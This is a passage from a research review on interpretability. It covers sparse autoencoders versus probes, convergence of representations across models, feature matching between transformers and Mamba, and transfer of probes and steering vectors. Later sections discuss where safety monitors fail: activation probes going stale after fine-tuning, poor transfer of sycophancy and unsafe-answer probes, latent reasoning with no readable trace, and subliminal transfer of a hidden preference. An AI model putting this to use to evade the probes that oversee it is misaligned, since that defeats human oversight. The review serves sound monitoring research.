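Probes have done well at detection. Chanin and colleagues' probe detected first letters more accurately than SAE features did. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) picked the most informative feature for each of a range of classification tasks and had GPT-4o describe it. GPT-4o described the feature for deciding whether a historical figure was male as "references to female individuals", which makes sense if the feature is inactive when the figure is a man. But some descriptions were wrong, and some features had no apparent connection with the task they helped to solve. The paper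 concedes that ordinary classifiers might have led to the same discoveries. It argues that SAEs can split a decision into several features that people can examine separately, whereas a probe gives only one broad direction.

*AxBench* (2025) compared methods of steering a model to include a given concept in its answers. GPT-4o rated each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. A zero on any of these made the overall score zero. Prompting and LoRA, which trains a small addition to the model's weights, were both much more effective than SAEs.

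*Steering LLMs?* argues that this result was partly unfair to SAEs because of how researchers had named and chosen the features. It replaced names written by language models with tags that people had given to their own posts on the Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball". It matched features to the tags they best predicted, kept only features likely to affect the output, and chose a separate steering strength for each. The SAEs then came close to LoRA, though they still trailed prompting. (Prompting has an advantage here, since developers train these models to follow instructions.)

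Several things changed at once, so the improvement can't all be attributed to better names. But features chosen only for how well they matched a tag also tended to push the model's writing towards that tag. This fits an earlier result: *Steering LLMs?* reports that *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) found some correlation between how interpretable features are and how useful they are for steering.

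The main advantage of an SAE is that it can find concepts nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe or a prompt needs a concept to start from. The improved method, which names features with tagged posts, gives up some of that advantage, because anyone with enough tagged posts about baseball could train a probe for baseball directly.

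## What different architectures and sizes of model represent alike

A feature can reappear with a new seed, have an accurate name and affect the output, yet exist only in the language model it came from. How likely this is depends on how much different models have in common.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that different models represent inputs in similar ways, and more so as the models improve. They wrote that neural networks with different training goals, data and kinds of input "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". A representation is the vector that a model produces for an input, such as a sentence or a photograph. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. In this analogy, text and images are the shadows, and the hypothesis is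 that models increasingly represent the reality that casts them.

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect different models to form similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few tasks. A larger network is more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, perhaps more strongly as they grow.

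"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" derives a result much like the one for word2vec. If a model learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from random pairs, the optimal dot products between its representations are PMI values plus a constant. If every event in the world had exactly one image and exactly one description, the PMI values would be the same for images and text, and so would the dot products. Colors give some support to this, because counts of which colors occur together in photographs produce roughly the same arrangement as language models' representations of color words.

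Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real observations don't correspond one-to-one with events in the world. For example, no photograph conveys the meaning of "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that two representations can agree only as far as their inputs share information. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align, but objects on philosophical grounds that the probabilities of events in the world are not a representation, so representations couldn't converge to them.

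### Agreement on neighbours and agreement on distances

The main evidence in the 2024 paper uses a measure called mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. You run the same n inputs through two models and find each input's k nearest neighbours in each. The score is the average share of neighbours in common:

overlap = (1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

To compare a vision model with a language model, you give one the photographs and the other the captions.

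Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses the whole arrangement. For each model, subtract the average vector from every representation and make a table K of the dot products between all pairs of inputs. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, treated as long lists of numbers:

CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖)

The two measures can disagree badly. Suppose three models each put four words at the corners of a rectangle:

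| Model | From "cat" to "dog" and from "car" to "bus" | From "cat" to "car" and from "dog" to "bus" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 |
| B | 9 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 9 |

In both A and B, the nearest word to "cat" is "dog" and the nearest to "car" is "bus". With k = 1, their overlap is a perfect 1, but their CKA is only 0.78 because the rectangles have very different shapes. B and C have nearly the same shape and a CKA of 0.98, but every word has a different nearest neighbour in C than in B, so their overlap is 0.

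Much of the argument since 2024 has been about whether different models converge in their relational structure (which inputs are near each other) or their metric geometry (the distances themselves).

Huh and colleagues compared language models with vision models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, measuring what fraction of each item's 10 nearest neighbours the two models shared. Better language models shared more neighbours with the vision models, but the highest overlap was 0.16. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement.

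### Correcting for size

Large models can get high similarity scores just by being large. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two causes. The first is width. If the vectors have more dimensions than there are test inputs, even random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so each input's dot product with itself is much larger than its dot products with other inputs. The tables of dot products for two unrelated models then both have a strong diagonal and little else, which makes their CKA high. The second is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score, so deeper models have more chances of a lucky match.

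Their correction is to shuffle which caption goes with which image and repeat the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. Many shuffles show what scores arise by chance. With τ as the score that only about 5 percent of shuffles exceed, the calibrated score is

(score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the score is below τ. A score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using the same 1,024 images. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They also found no agreement on distances within neighbourhoods. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are local neighbours. This is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, which implies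 it.

### How near is a neighbour?

Among 1,024 inputs, the ten nearest are the closest 1 percent, which may not be very close. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, searched for neighbours in much larger collections. For one vision model and one language model, the overlap between their nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 inputs to 0.008 with 15 million. In a larger collection, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car might be a car in the same pose for the vision model, but a caption about the same make of car for the language model. When the number of neighbours compared was kept at 1 percent of the collection, the overlap was stable.

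Overlap stayed much higher between models with the same kind of input, at 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. In another test, Koepke and colleagues gave six language models long captions of photographs and compared how each ranked the distances between captions from the same category, such as one breed of dog. The rank correlations were 0.94 to 0.98, even between models from different families. So language models' representations match one another in fine detail, but match those of vision models mainly on broad categories.

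Koepke and colleagues also extended the 2024 comparison to 55 language models. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the recent models did not follow the earlier trend, and their agreement with the vision model levelled off.

### Relations across the whole space

Gröger and colleagues had compared a local measure of relations with global measures of distance, so their measures differed both in scale and in whether they used distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separated these two differences in September by adding a global measure that compares links rather than distances. It uses the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. To build one, you keep adding the shortest link that joins two groups not yet connected. A tree for n inputs has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of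 these that appear in both models' trees.

After calibration, all 204 pairs of models shared more links than chance would explain, and the overlap generally rose with model size. You et al. conclude that relational structure converges globally as well as locally.

To test distances, they gave each shared neighbour or link a weight that depends on how well its lengths in the two models agree:

weight = e^(−|log d_A − log d_B| / τ)

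Here d_A and d_B are the two lengths, after rescaling each model's distances, and τ is now a tolerance. With τ = 0.1, a link that is 10 percent longer in one model counts for 0.39. This is how much of the original score remained on average:

| Tolerance τ | Neighbour overlap | Spanning-tree overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The better evidence that distances fail to converge is that the rise in scores with model size also flattened. The lower scores in the table don't show this on their own, because a stricter rule is bound to lower scores. Scores in the two columns fall together, which suggests that the difference between relations and distances matters more than that between local and global.

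### An objection to the correction

In October, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) challenged both conclusions. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88 percent of those that vision and language models had in common. The supposedly global measure was therefore mostly local. The remaining links also matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs, so the models share some structure beyond nearest neighbours. But Shi and colleagues could not establish that these links matched better as models grew, which leaves little evidence that this structure is converging.

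Their objection to the calibration is more technical. If you shuffle the pairing of m inputs, the average CKA is

√(D_A × D_B) / (m − 1)

where D is a layer's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which its vectors vary. The equivalent for neighbour overlap is k / (m − 1), which is the same for every layer and model.

Suppose a vision layer has an effective dimension of 400, and the highest effective dimension of any layer is 100 in a small language model and 400 in a larger one. With 1,024 inputs, the CKA expected by chance is about 0.20 for the small model and 0.39 for the large one. If their best observed scores are 0.50 and 0.55, using the chance values as thresholds gives calibrated scores of 0.38 and 0.26, so the small model now scores higher. The threshold and the best score can come from different layers.

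Shi and colleagues checked this in four families of language models. The figures are rank correlations between a language model's size and its best CKA with a vision model, averaged over 17 vision models:

| Family | Parameters | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
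| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained in Pythia, where the score rose faster than the threshold. When they compared layers at a fixed position, halfway through or at the end, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any model family. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

That seems right, but it doesn't restore support for the Platonic hypothesis. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have three sizes each in this test, too few for a significant trend. The team expected LLaMA-1's trend to persist when they calibrated each pair of layers before choosing the best, but it reversed. Data preparation also affects the results. In BLOOMZ's middle layers, CKA and neighbour overlap both rose with model size when the team clipped extreme values, as Huh and colleagues had, and both fell without clipping.

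Shi and colleagues also tested whether vision and language models rank distances alike but use different scales. If so, an increasing curve should convert one model's distances into the other's. Allowing any such curve instead of a straight line explained at most about 0.1 percent more of the difference, so the models differ in which things they place farther apart.

Part of the collapse that Koepke and colleagues found occurs because a fixed k covers shorter distances as a collection grows. But the size of the effect depends on the models. Each time the number of images doubled, the overlap fell by about a third between vision and language models and by about 14 percent between two vision models. Between two Pythia models that differed only in their seed, it fell by less than 1 percent.

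### Similar spaces of features

Even if two models place the same items near each other, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) may not find the same features in both. Two SAEs trained on the same model can cover much the same space with different axes. Researchers have therefore both matched individual features and compared how whole sets of features are arranged.

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared arrangements:

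1. Run the same text through two language models, and pair each feature in one with the feature in the other whose activity correlates with it most.
2. Discard pairs that respond mainly to spaces, punctuation and the like, pairs with no word in common among their top five tokens, and pairs that share a partner.
3. Compare how the remaining features' decoder directions are arranged in the two models.

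They compared the two feature spaces with two measures. SVCCA reduces each space to its main directions and finds combinations of them that correlate across the spaces, so it tolerates rotation and stretching. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) ranks the distances between features in each space and correlates the rankings. For middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when features were paired at random. RSA was only 0.195, though random pairing gave almost exactly zero.

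The two spaces are therefore similar if you can stretch them, but much less so if distances have to be in the same order. The result also covers only a minority of features, because typically 10 to 30 percent of the pairs remained after the second step. The random pairings show that the similarity among those pairs is real, but the other features could be quite different.

Some groups of related features were also arranged similarly in different models. Between Pythia 70M and Pythia 160M, the SVCCA score was 0.83 for 24 features about emotions and 0.65 for 126 features about the calendar, compared with 0.15 and 0.07 after shuffling. Features about countries scored 0.72 between the two Pythia models but only 0.39 between two generations of Gemma, which was not significantly higher than the score after shuffling.

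Features in two models can match well individually without being arranged similarly. Lan and colleagues mention sets of feature pairs whose activity correlated at about 0.6 on average, but whose SVCCA score, which measures similarity of arrangement, was about 0.03.

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) goes further and trains a single SAE for Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3, after converting their activations to a shared space. The SAE is scored by how well each language model predicts text when its activations are replaced with the SAE's reconstructions. On a scale where 0 means replacing the activations with zeros and 1 means doing as well as an SAE made for that model, the shared SAE scored 0.94 to 0.99. Zeros are a very weak baseline, which makes these scores look better than they are. Still, one SAE can evidently serve several models if their activations are first converted to a shared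 space. This result is about the activation spaces as a whole, and SAEs trained separately on each model might still learn different features.

### Matching features between transformers and Mamba

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) offers the clearest comparison of individual features between architectures. It compares Pythia 160M, a transformer, with a 130-million-parameter Mamba model. Mamba, a state space model, compresses the text so far into a fixed-size memory, as Elman's network did, whereas a transformer can access every earlier token directly.

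The team trained an SAE with 24,576 features on every layer of both models and ran a million tokens through them. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most. They then did the same with a second Pythia model that had another seed, and with a second set of SAEs for the original Pythia model:

| Pythia features compared with | Average best correlation |
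|---|---|
| New SAEs on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| SAEs on a Pythia model with another seed | 0.76 |
| SAEs on Mamba | 0.74 |

Changing the architecture lowered similarity by only 0.02 more than changing the model's seed did. Much of the mismatch appeared even when only the SAE changed. Individual neurons showed almost no similarity between the two architectures, so the comparison needed SAEs or a similar method.

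A few details make the result less impressive. Several Pythia features can have the same Mamba partner, so the matches aren't strictly one-to-one. Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12, which gives each Pythia feature twice as many possible partners and may raise that score a little. Correlation measures only when two features are active and how strongly. The stricter tests within a single model also compared the features' directions, which can't be compared directly between models with different axes.

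Scores also varied widely around the average. More than 30 percent of Pythia's features had a match above 0.95, and these were mostly simple ones that respond to a single token, such as a prefix, a digit or a punctuation mark. More complex features typically scored between 0.3 and 0.8. Heap and colleagues showed that even SAEs trained on random networks find features for single words, so the best matches may reflect the shared vocabulary more than anything the two models learned. The features that matter most for safety, such as one for deception, are presumably among the complex ones.

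Wang and colleagues also found a shared mechanism. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry", both models can predict "Potter" by looking up what followed "Harry" before. A transformer does this with two attention heads, one that links each token to the one before it and another that finds the earlier match. Mamba's equivalent combines neighbouring tokens and writes the result to memory one position later than expected, for reasons the team doesn't know.

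*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, 2026), a newer study, reports even closer agreement. It compared Mamba 130M with Pythia 70M on ten million tokens and found no systematic divergence. It reports that 99.98 percent of Mamba's features cluster towards the top of the observed range of similarity scores. SAEs trained twice on one model agree far less, so the study's similarity measure is probably more lenient. Nagaraj calls the support preliminary.

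Diffusion language models differ more, because they start from text with masked tokens and fill in the gaps instead of writing from left to right. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) trains SAEs on four of them, sampling activations at many masking rates because the activations, unlike those of ordinary language models, vary with the share of tokens masked. *DLM-Scope* (2026) trains separate SAEs for masked and unmasked positions. These papers show that SAEs can be adapted to diffusion models, but not that diffusion models learn the same features as ordinary ones. Matching features between the two kinds of model would be harder than between ordinary models, because a feature in a diffusion model could behave differently at each masking rate. Matching by activity is also simplest when both models split text into the same tokens, and two of the four models in *Steering Without Breaking* have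 large multilingual vocabularies.

### Do layers separate grammar from topics?

Older methods that used adjacent words produced mostly grammatical classes, while those that used words from the same passage or document produced topics. The layers of a language model might be divided the same way, with grammar in the early layers and topics in the later ones.

There is good evidence that different models order their layers in partly similar ways. Wang and colleagues found that features in Pythia, which has 12 layers, usually had their best match at about the same relative depth in Mamba, which has 24, so layer 6 in Pythia corresponded to layer 12 in Mamba. Lan and colleagues found that middle layers were the most alike between models, while the first layer was not significantly similar to any layer in the other model. Groups of features with a shared meaning, such as emotions, also matched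 best in the middle layers. Heap and colleagues found that in trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words.

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Lan and colleagues tested whether early features are grammatical and later ones topical, though these findings would fit a progression from single words to broader meanings. There are reasons to doubt such a neat division. Brown clustering counts only adjacent words, but attention can reach distant text even in a transformer's early layers, and every Mamba layer has one component for nearby tokens and another for long-term memory.

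The "Harry Potter" mechanism doesn't fit either category. It depends on which words are adjacent, like a Brown cluster, but it can use a pair from much earlier in the text. The last layers are also a problem for the idea, because they were less alike across models than the middle ones and must predict a particular next token, which requires grammar as much as topic.

A direct test would be to shuffle the distant text while keeping the last few words, then do the reverse, and record which features change at each layer. If the old division holds, features in early layers should depend mainly on nearby words, and features in later layers on distant text.

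### Shared training text as a rival explanation

Models may represent things alike because they learned from much the same text. Both of Wang and colleagues' models trained on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and most large language models learn from overlapping parts of the web. Koepke and colleagues describe the broad agreement between vision and language models as "expected from overlapping internet data", though they didn't test this by varying the data.

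This explanation partly agrees with the Platonic hypothesis, since Huh and colleagues themselves derive convergence from co-occurrence statistics. The two explanations lead to different predictions when the training data changes. If models converge because they describe the same world, models trained on unrelated texts about that world should still agree, but if they converge because they share text, agreement should fall as the texts diverge.

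Some results favor the first explanation. Huh and colleagues cite work that successfully joined the first part of a model trained on one language, such as English, to the last part of a model trained on another, such as French. They also cite a vision model trained on pictures of objects that worked when joined to one trained on pictures of places. The agreement on colors between photographs and text is hard to attribute to shared text.

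Agreement is weakest between vision and language models, whose training data is least alike. Captions leave out much of what a photograph shows, which could explain the weaker agreement whether or not shared training text makes models agree. But when Koepke and colleagues used longer captions, agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words and remained well below the level between two vision models.

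Models trained on similar data can still represent it differently. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of very simple networks, from different random starting values, to reconstruct data drawn from the same source. Without a penalty on large weights, none of the pairs met the team's standards for agreement on neighbours or distances, however much data they had. With the penalty, they agreed reliably once there was enough data. So the training method can also make models alike, and developers tend to copy one another's methods. Huh and colleagues similarly suggest that researchers' preferences and the available hardware may push models towards the same designs.

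Wang and colleagues kept the text the same and changed the architecture. Separating these explanations would also require keeping the architecture and tokenizer the same and training two models on English texts that share no documents or sources. If the average best correlation stayed near the 0.76 that Wang and colleagues found for a new seed, shared text would be a poor explanation. If it fell well below 0.74, the choice of text would matter more than the choice between a transformer and Mamba.

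## Which interpretability findings carry over to new systems

Developers replace their language models often, so an interpretability finding is more useful if it applies to the next model. Whether it does depends on the kind of finding. Some findings are general regularities, such as the circle that the months form in a model's activations. Some are methods, such as training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which researchers can repeat on a new model. Others are particular features or directions catalogued in one model, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet.

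A method can carry over to a new system even if the classes or features it produced do not. For example, Brown clustering works on both French and English, but the 1,000 classes that the IBM team made from English text are no use for French.

### Predictions from 1992, 2003 and 2013

A rough way to check which findings carry over is to ask what someone who knew only Brown clustering, LDA or word2vec could have correctly predicted about today's models. No study has scored such predictions, so the answers are inferences, and hindsight makes correct predictions seem more likely than they were.

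In 1992, a researcher could have predicted that a program trained to predict text would treat words with similar neighbours alike. The researcher could also have predicted that mutual information would remain a useful training goal, since Stratos still got good results with it in 2018. But the researcher might have expected each word to stay in one class, which is wrong for models whose activations depend on context, and the IBM team's list of classes doesn't describe anything inside a transformer.

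In 2003, LDA assumed that each text mixes a few classes out of many, and SAEs assume much the same about activations. Early LDA users could also have predicted that repeated SAE runs would give different results, and that changing the number of classes would change what each class meant. But one LDA topic, which mixed schools with Haitian presidents, was useless outside the news articles it was learned from.

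By 2013, a researcher could have predicted that differences between vectors would represent relations in later systems. Subtracting one average activation from another is now a common way to make a steering vector. But the specific numbers in word2vec's vector for "king" did not carry over even to a second embedding trained from a different random seed.

On this record, regularities carry over best, methods carry over after some rebuilding, and catalogues hardly carry over at all. But the regularities that carried over are vague, which limits their use. Knowing that similar words have similar vectors, for example, doesn't help anyone find a feature for deception in a new model. An old catalogue might help if a simple conversion could map its entries to that model.

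### Moving tools between models

A direction from one model is meaningless in another, because the two models use different axes and often different numbers of dimensions. One solution is to fit a conversion between the two models. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) ran 600 unlabelled sentences through two models, found the rotation that best aligned the two sets of activations, and applied that rotation to a probe. They did this for all 30 ordered pairs of six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters.

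Another solution is to describe each input by its position relative to shared examples, called anchors. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) measured the angle between an input's activations and those of each anchor, and trained probes on the angles. Suppose an input has the activation (1, 0) in one model and two anchors have (0, 1) and (1, 1), so the angles are 90 and 45 degrees. If a second model rotates this arrangement by a quarter turn, the three activations become (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (−1, 1). Every vector has changed, but the angles are the same, so a probe trained on the first model's angles works on the second.

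Researchers have also moved other tools between models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, moved probes and steering vectors using linear maps, which can stretch a space as well as rotate it. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, moved whole SAEs from small models to larger ones in the same family. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) moved facts between models trained on different languages by overwriting one model's activations with converted activations from another, then checked whether the answer, such as the name of a capital city, changed accordingly.

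Probes get the same kind of ranking score as Lim and colleagues' stability predictor, where guessing gets 0.5. If the new model's own probe scores 0.90, it is 0.40 above chance. A probe moved to that model that scores 0.86 is 0.36 above chance, so it keeps 90 percent of the above-chance score.

| Study | What moved | Adjustment | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpman and Altun | Probes for properties of a prompt, among four model families | Rotation fitted on 600 unlabelled sentences | 94 to 99.5% of above-chance accuracy |
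| Bakker and Louizos | Probes for answers, safety and correct mathematics | Angles to 300 or 600 anchors | 85 to 99% of above-chance accuracy, averaged by type of task |
| Sadeghi and Becker | Probes for truthfulness and sentiment, among three families | Linear map fitted on 12,800 unlabelled texts | 81 to 91% of above-chance accuracy |
| Sadeghi and Becker | Steering vectors for the same concepts | Linear map fitted on the same texts | 44 to 93% of the steering effect |
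| Chen and colleagues | An SAE, from Gemma 2 2B to 9B | Linear map | Usable only after more training: unexplained variance rose from 21 to 42% |
| *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* | Facts, from an English model to models of five other languages | Rotation | 66 to 85% success, compared with 76 to 98% within one model |

The languages result is some evidence that shared training text is not the only reason models are alike. Models of English and Japanese presumably learned from few of the same documents, yet a rotation was enough to transfer facts from one to the other.

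Detecting a concept carried over better than controlling it. In 11 of Sadeghi and Becker's 12 comparisons, the probe kept a larger share of its performance than the steering vector did. But nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the thresholds they had fixed in advance. The maps also fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than neutral text, so some of the steering loss may come from the maps rather than the models.

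Probes for a model's own behavior lost more performance when moved to another model than probes for properties of the prompt. Alpman and Altun tested probes for sycophancy, here meaning that the model changes its answer to match the user's bias. The simplest probe scored 0.78 on its own model and 0.71 on another, while a more elaborate one fell from 0.82 to 0.62. Scores fell partly because different models are sycophantic on different prompts, so the correct labels change with the model. Alpman and Altun attribute 31 percent of the simplest probe's loss to this change in labels and the rest to the probe's direction.

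Averages also obscure cases where a moved probe fails completely. Bakker and Louizos moved probes that predict whether a model will solve a mathematics problem. On GPT-OSS 20B, a moved probe scored 0.52, close to guessing. A probe trained on that model scored about 0.79, so the information was present but in a form the moved probe couldn't detect. Results on the same model also varied by task. Moved probes for trivia questions averaged at least 0.94, but those for unsafe answers scored only 0.58 and 0.67 on two sets of prompts. A difference in size alone was less of an obstacle. On multiple-choice questions, a probe moved from a Llama model with one billion parameters to one with 70 billion scored 0.948, compared with 0.960 for the large model's own probe.

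Moving a probe from one model to another often saves little work. Alpman and Altun found that a new probe needed at most four labelled examples from the new model to match the moved probe on one test of unsafe prompts, and 19 to 57 examples on the other three main tasks. They recommend retraining whenever the original data is available.

Conversions that fitted the anchor sentences more closely also transferred probes less well. The more flexible conversions shrank some directions more than others, which distorted the probe. A close match on ordinary sentences is therefore poor evidence that a particular safety probe has transferred accurately.

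Transferring an SAE from a small model to a larger one is useful in practice because it reduces the computation needed for training. The transferred SAE covers only as many dimensions as the small model has, so it can't represent the larger model's whole space. But when Chen and colleagues used one as the starting point for training on Pythia 160M, they needed 30 to 50 percent less computation to explain about 90 percent of the variance.

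Some directions appear not to transfer between models because nobody converted them for the new model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained models on lists of numbers written by a version of Qwen2.5 7B that preferred cats. After training, another copy of Qwen2.5 7B expressed this preference in 67.7 percent of its answers, up from 2 percent. The preference hardly changed in Qwen models of four other sizes. This shows that raw directions are specific to one pretraining run, but the experiment did not test converted directions. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) used a linear map to convert steering vectors from Llama 3 models with one and three billion parameters for use in one with eight billion, and most had effects similar to the originals.

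### What later training changes

Many new systems are retrained versions of older ones. After pretraining on ordinary text, developers usually fine-tune a model on conversations and then apply reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards outputs that score well on some test. The network keeps its dimensions, so researchers can try a tool built for the earlier version without converting it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) applied an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the base version of GPT-4o, to conversations with later versions.

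A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on a base model can fit a chat model well overall but reconstruct a particular direction less accurately. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applied a base-model SAE to a chat version of Gemma, and the SAE's loss was similar to that of one trained on the chat model. But its reconstruction of the refusal direction, which controls whether the model declines a request, had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the original, leaving about 26 percent of the direction's squared length unaccounted for. The chat-trained SAE reached 0.98, leaving 4 percent. Models learn to refuse requests largely in later training, so you would expect a base-model SAE to miss this kind of behavior.

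Probes can also go out of date. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) kept safety probes fixed while updating the models. Storing the weights at lower precision did little harm, but fine-tuning often made the probes unreliable. The relevant information usually remained in the activations but no longer lay along the probe's direction. Researchers could sometimes realign the two without labels, but they would need to retest the probe after the update to know that realignment was necessary.

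Steering vectors sometimes still work after a model is retrained. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) took vectors that improve performance on mathematics and swapped them, unchanged, among the base, chat and mathematics versions of the same models. Most swaps still helped.

The detailed comparisons before and after RL come from very small models. *SAEPO* (2026) gave the same text to Qwen3 1.7B before and after RL and used the same SAE for both versions of the model. On mathematics, the average cosine between the activations and their reconstructions fell from 0.957 to between 0.932 and 0.940, and it fell less on code. Between 94.3 and 97.1 percent of the 1,000 most active features remained in the top 1,000. This is reassuring about common features, but the top-1,000 comparison doesn't cover rare ones.

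In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained one SAE on activations pooled from Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct and from checkpoints saved during RL on mathematics, so that each feature had the same direction in every checkpoint. Only about ten features changed substantially, and the changes were largest in late layers. The features that strengthened respond to things like arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the marks around formulas. Some of those that weakened respond to the objects and units in a problem.

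Adding the strengthened directions to the original model's activations, without any RL, raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5 to 19 percent, compared with 17.5 percent after RL. The share of correct answers regardless of format changed much less. In this experiment, RL had mostly taught the model to put answers it could already produce into the required format.

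Longer training had a larger effect, with another 2,000 steps raising the share of correct answers, in any format, from 30 to 41 percent. The team also found 29 problems that a related model answered correctly only after RL, but the version before RL solved each of them at least once in 64 attempts. Commercial models presumably go through far more RL than this, so it is still unknown whether they form new features during it.

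Crosscoders, a common tool for finding features that later training adds to a model, can exaggerate how many there are. The version used in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) learns one dictionary for two models, with a separate direction in each model for every feature. A feature looks new if its direction in the base model has almost no length. But *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) shows that the L1 penalty used to train the crosscoder can shrink that direction to zero even when the base model has the feature. The paper's remedy is to check directly how much of the base model's activations the feature can reconstruct.

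### Reasoning outside words

Most reasoning models write out intermediate steps that people can read. Latent reasoning models instead pass vectors from one step to the next. Probes and sparse autoencoders still apply because they need only activations, but there is no written reasoning to compare their results with.

Early results are mixed. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) found that the expected steps could usually be decoded from the vectors when the model's answer was right, but less readily when it was wrong, which is when an explanation would be most useful. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that the vectors encode meaningful steps in models with up to eight billion parameters, and that shifting the vectors along directions found by probes improves the models' reasoning.

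*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) reports that patterns credited to latent reasoning also appear in similar models that don't feed vectors back, and even in untrained ones. The same objection applied to Elman's network and to SAEs on random transformers. It doesn't rule out results from experiments that change the vectors, since those measure an effect on the output. For this kind of system, methods that intervene seem more likely to carry over than methods that only look for familiar patterns.

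### Concepts without human names

A more capable system might also rely on concepts that people have no words for. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues ran the best-known test of this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. They then showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated the concepts, and all four became better at solving such positions.

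The grandmasters could learn a concept from examples without having a name for it. This suggests testing unnamed features in language models by showing people some passages that activate a feature, then asking them to pick out other passages that do. The automated naming procedure might discard such a feature, because a language model's best description of it would be vague and score badly.

The result is encouraging but narrow. Four players are a small sample, and they were among the people best prepared to learn new ideas in chess. Chess positions also have better and worse moves, so improvement is easy to measure. It is less clear how to test whether someone has learned a concept that a language model uses in, say, planning a long task. Success with some of AlphaZero's concepts also doesn't show that people could learn all of them.

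### Are rare dangerous concepts the hardest to find?

SAEs will probably miss rare concepts. A concept that appears once in ten million tokens appears only about 50 times in 500 million, so a feature for it would hardly reduce the loss. Peng and colleagues' theory guarantees only the most common features, and the unstable features in Gerasimov and colleagues' runs were active less often than the stable ones. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) also identifies slow learning of rare features as a problem. Its sparse coding method can compensate for this and detected rare features better than ordinary SAEs on artificial data.

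Rarity also seems to affect how well tools transfer between models. Chen and colleagues transferred steering vectors that make a model answer in a particular language. Some worked well and others hardly at all, and the vectors for more common languages tended to do better. In GPT-2, features for sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while features for meaning, which presumably include many concepts that matter for safety, tended to transfer either very well or very badly.

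But frequency is a weak guide to what an SAE will find. In Lim and colleagues' tests, it was only slightly better than guessing at predicting which features would reappear. Frequency also depends on the text. Refusals are rare on web pages and common in chat logs, and the SAE trained on a chat model captured the refusal direction almost completely. Researchers who know which concept worries them can therefore collect text where it is common, but this doesn't help with dangers nobody has thought of.

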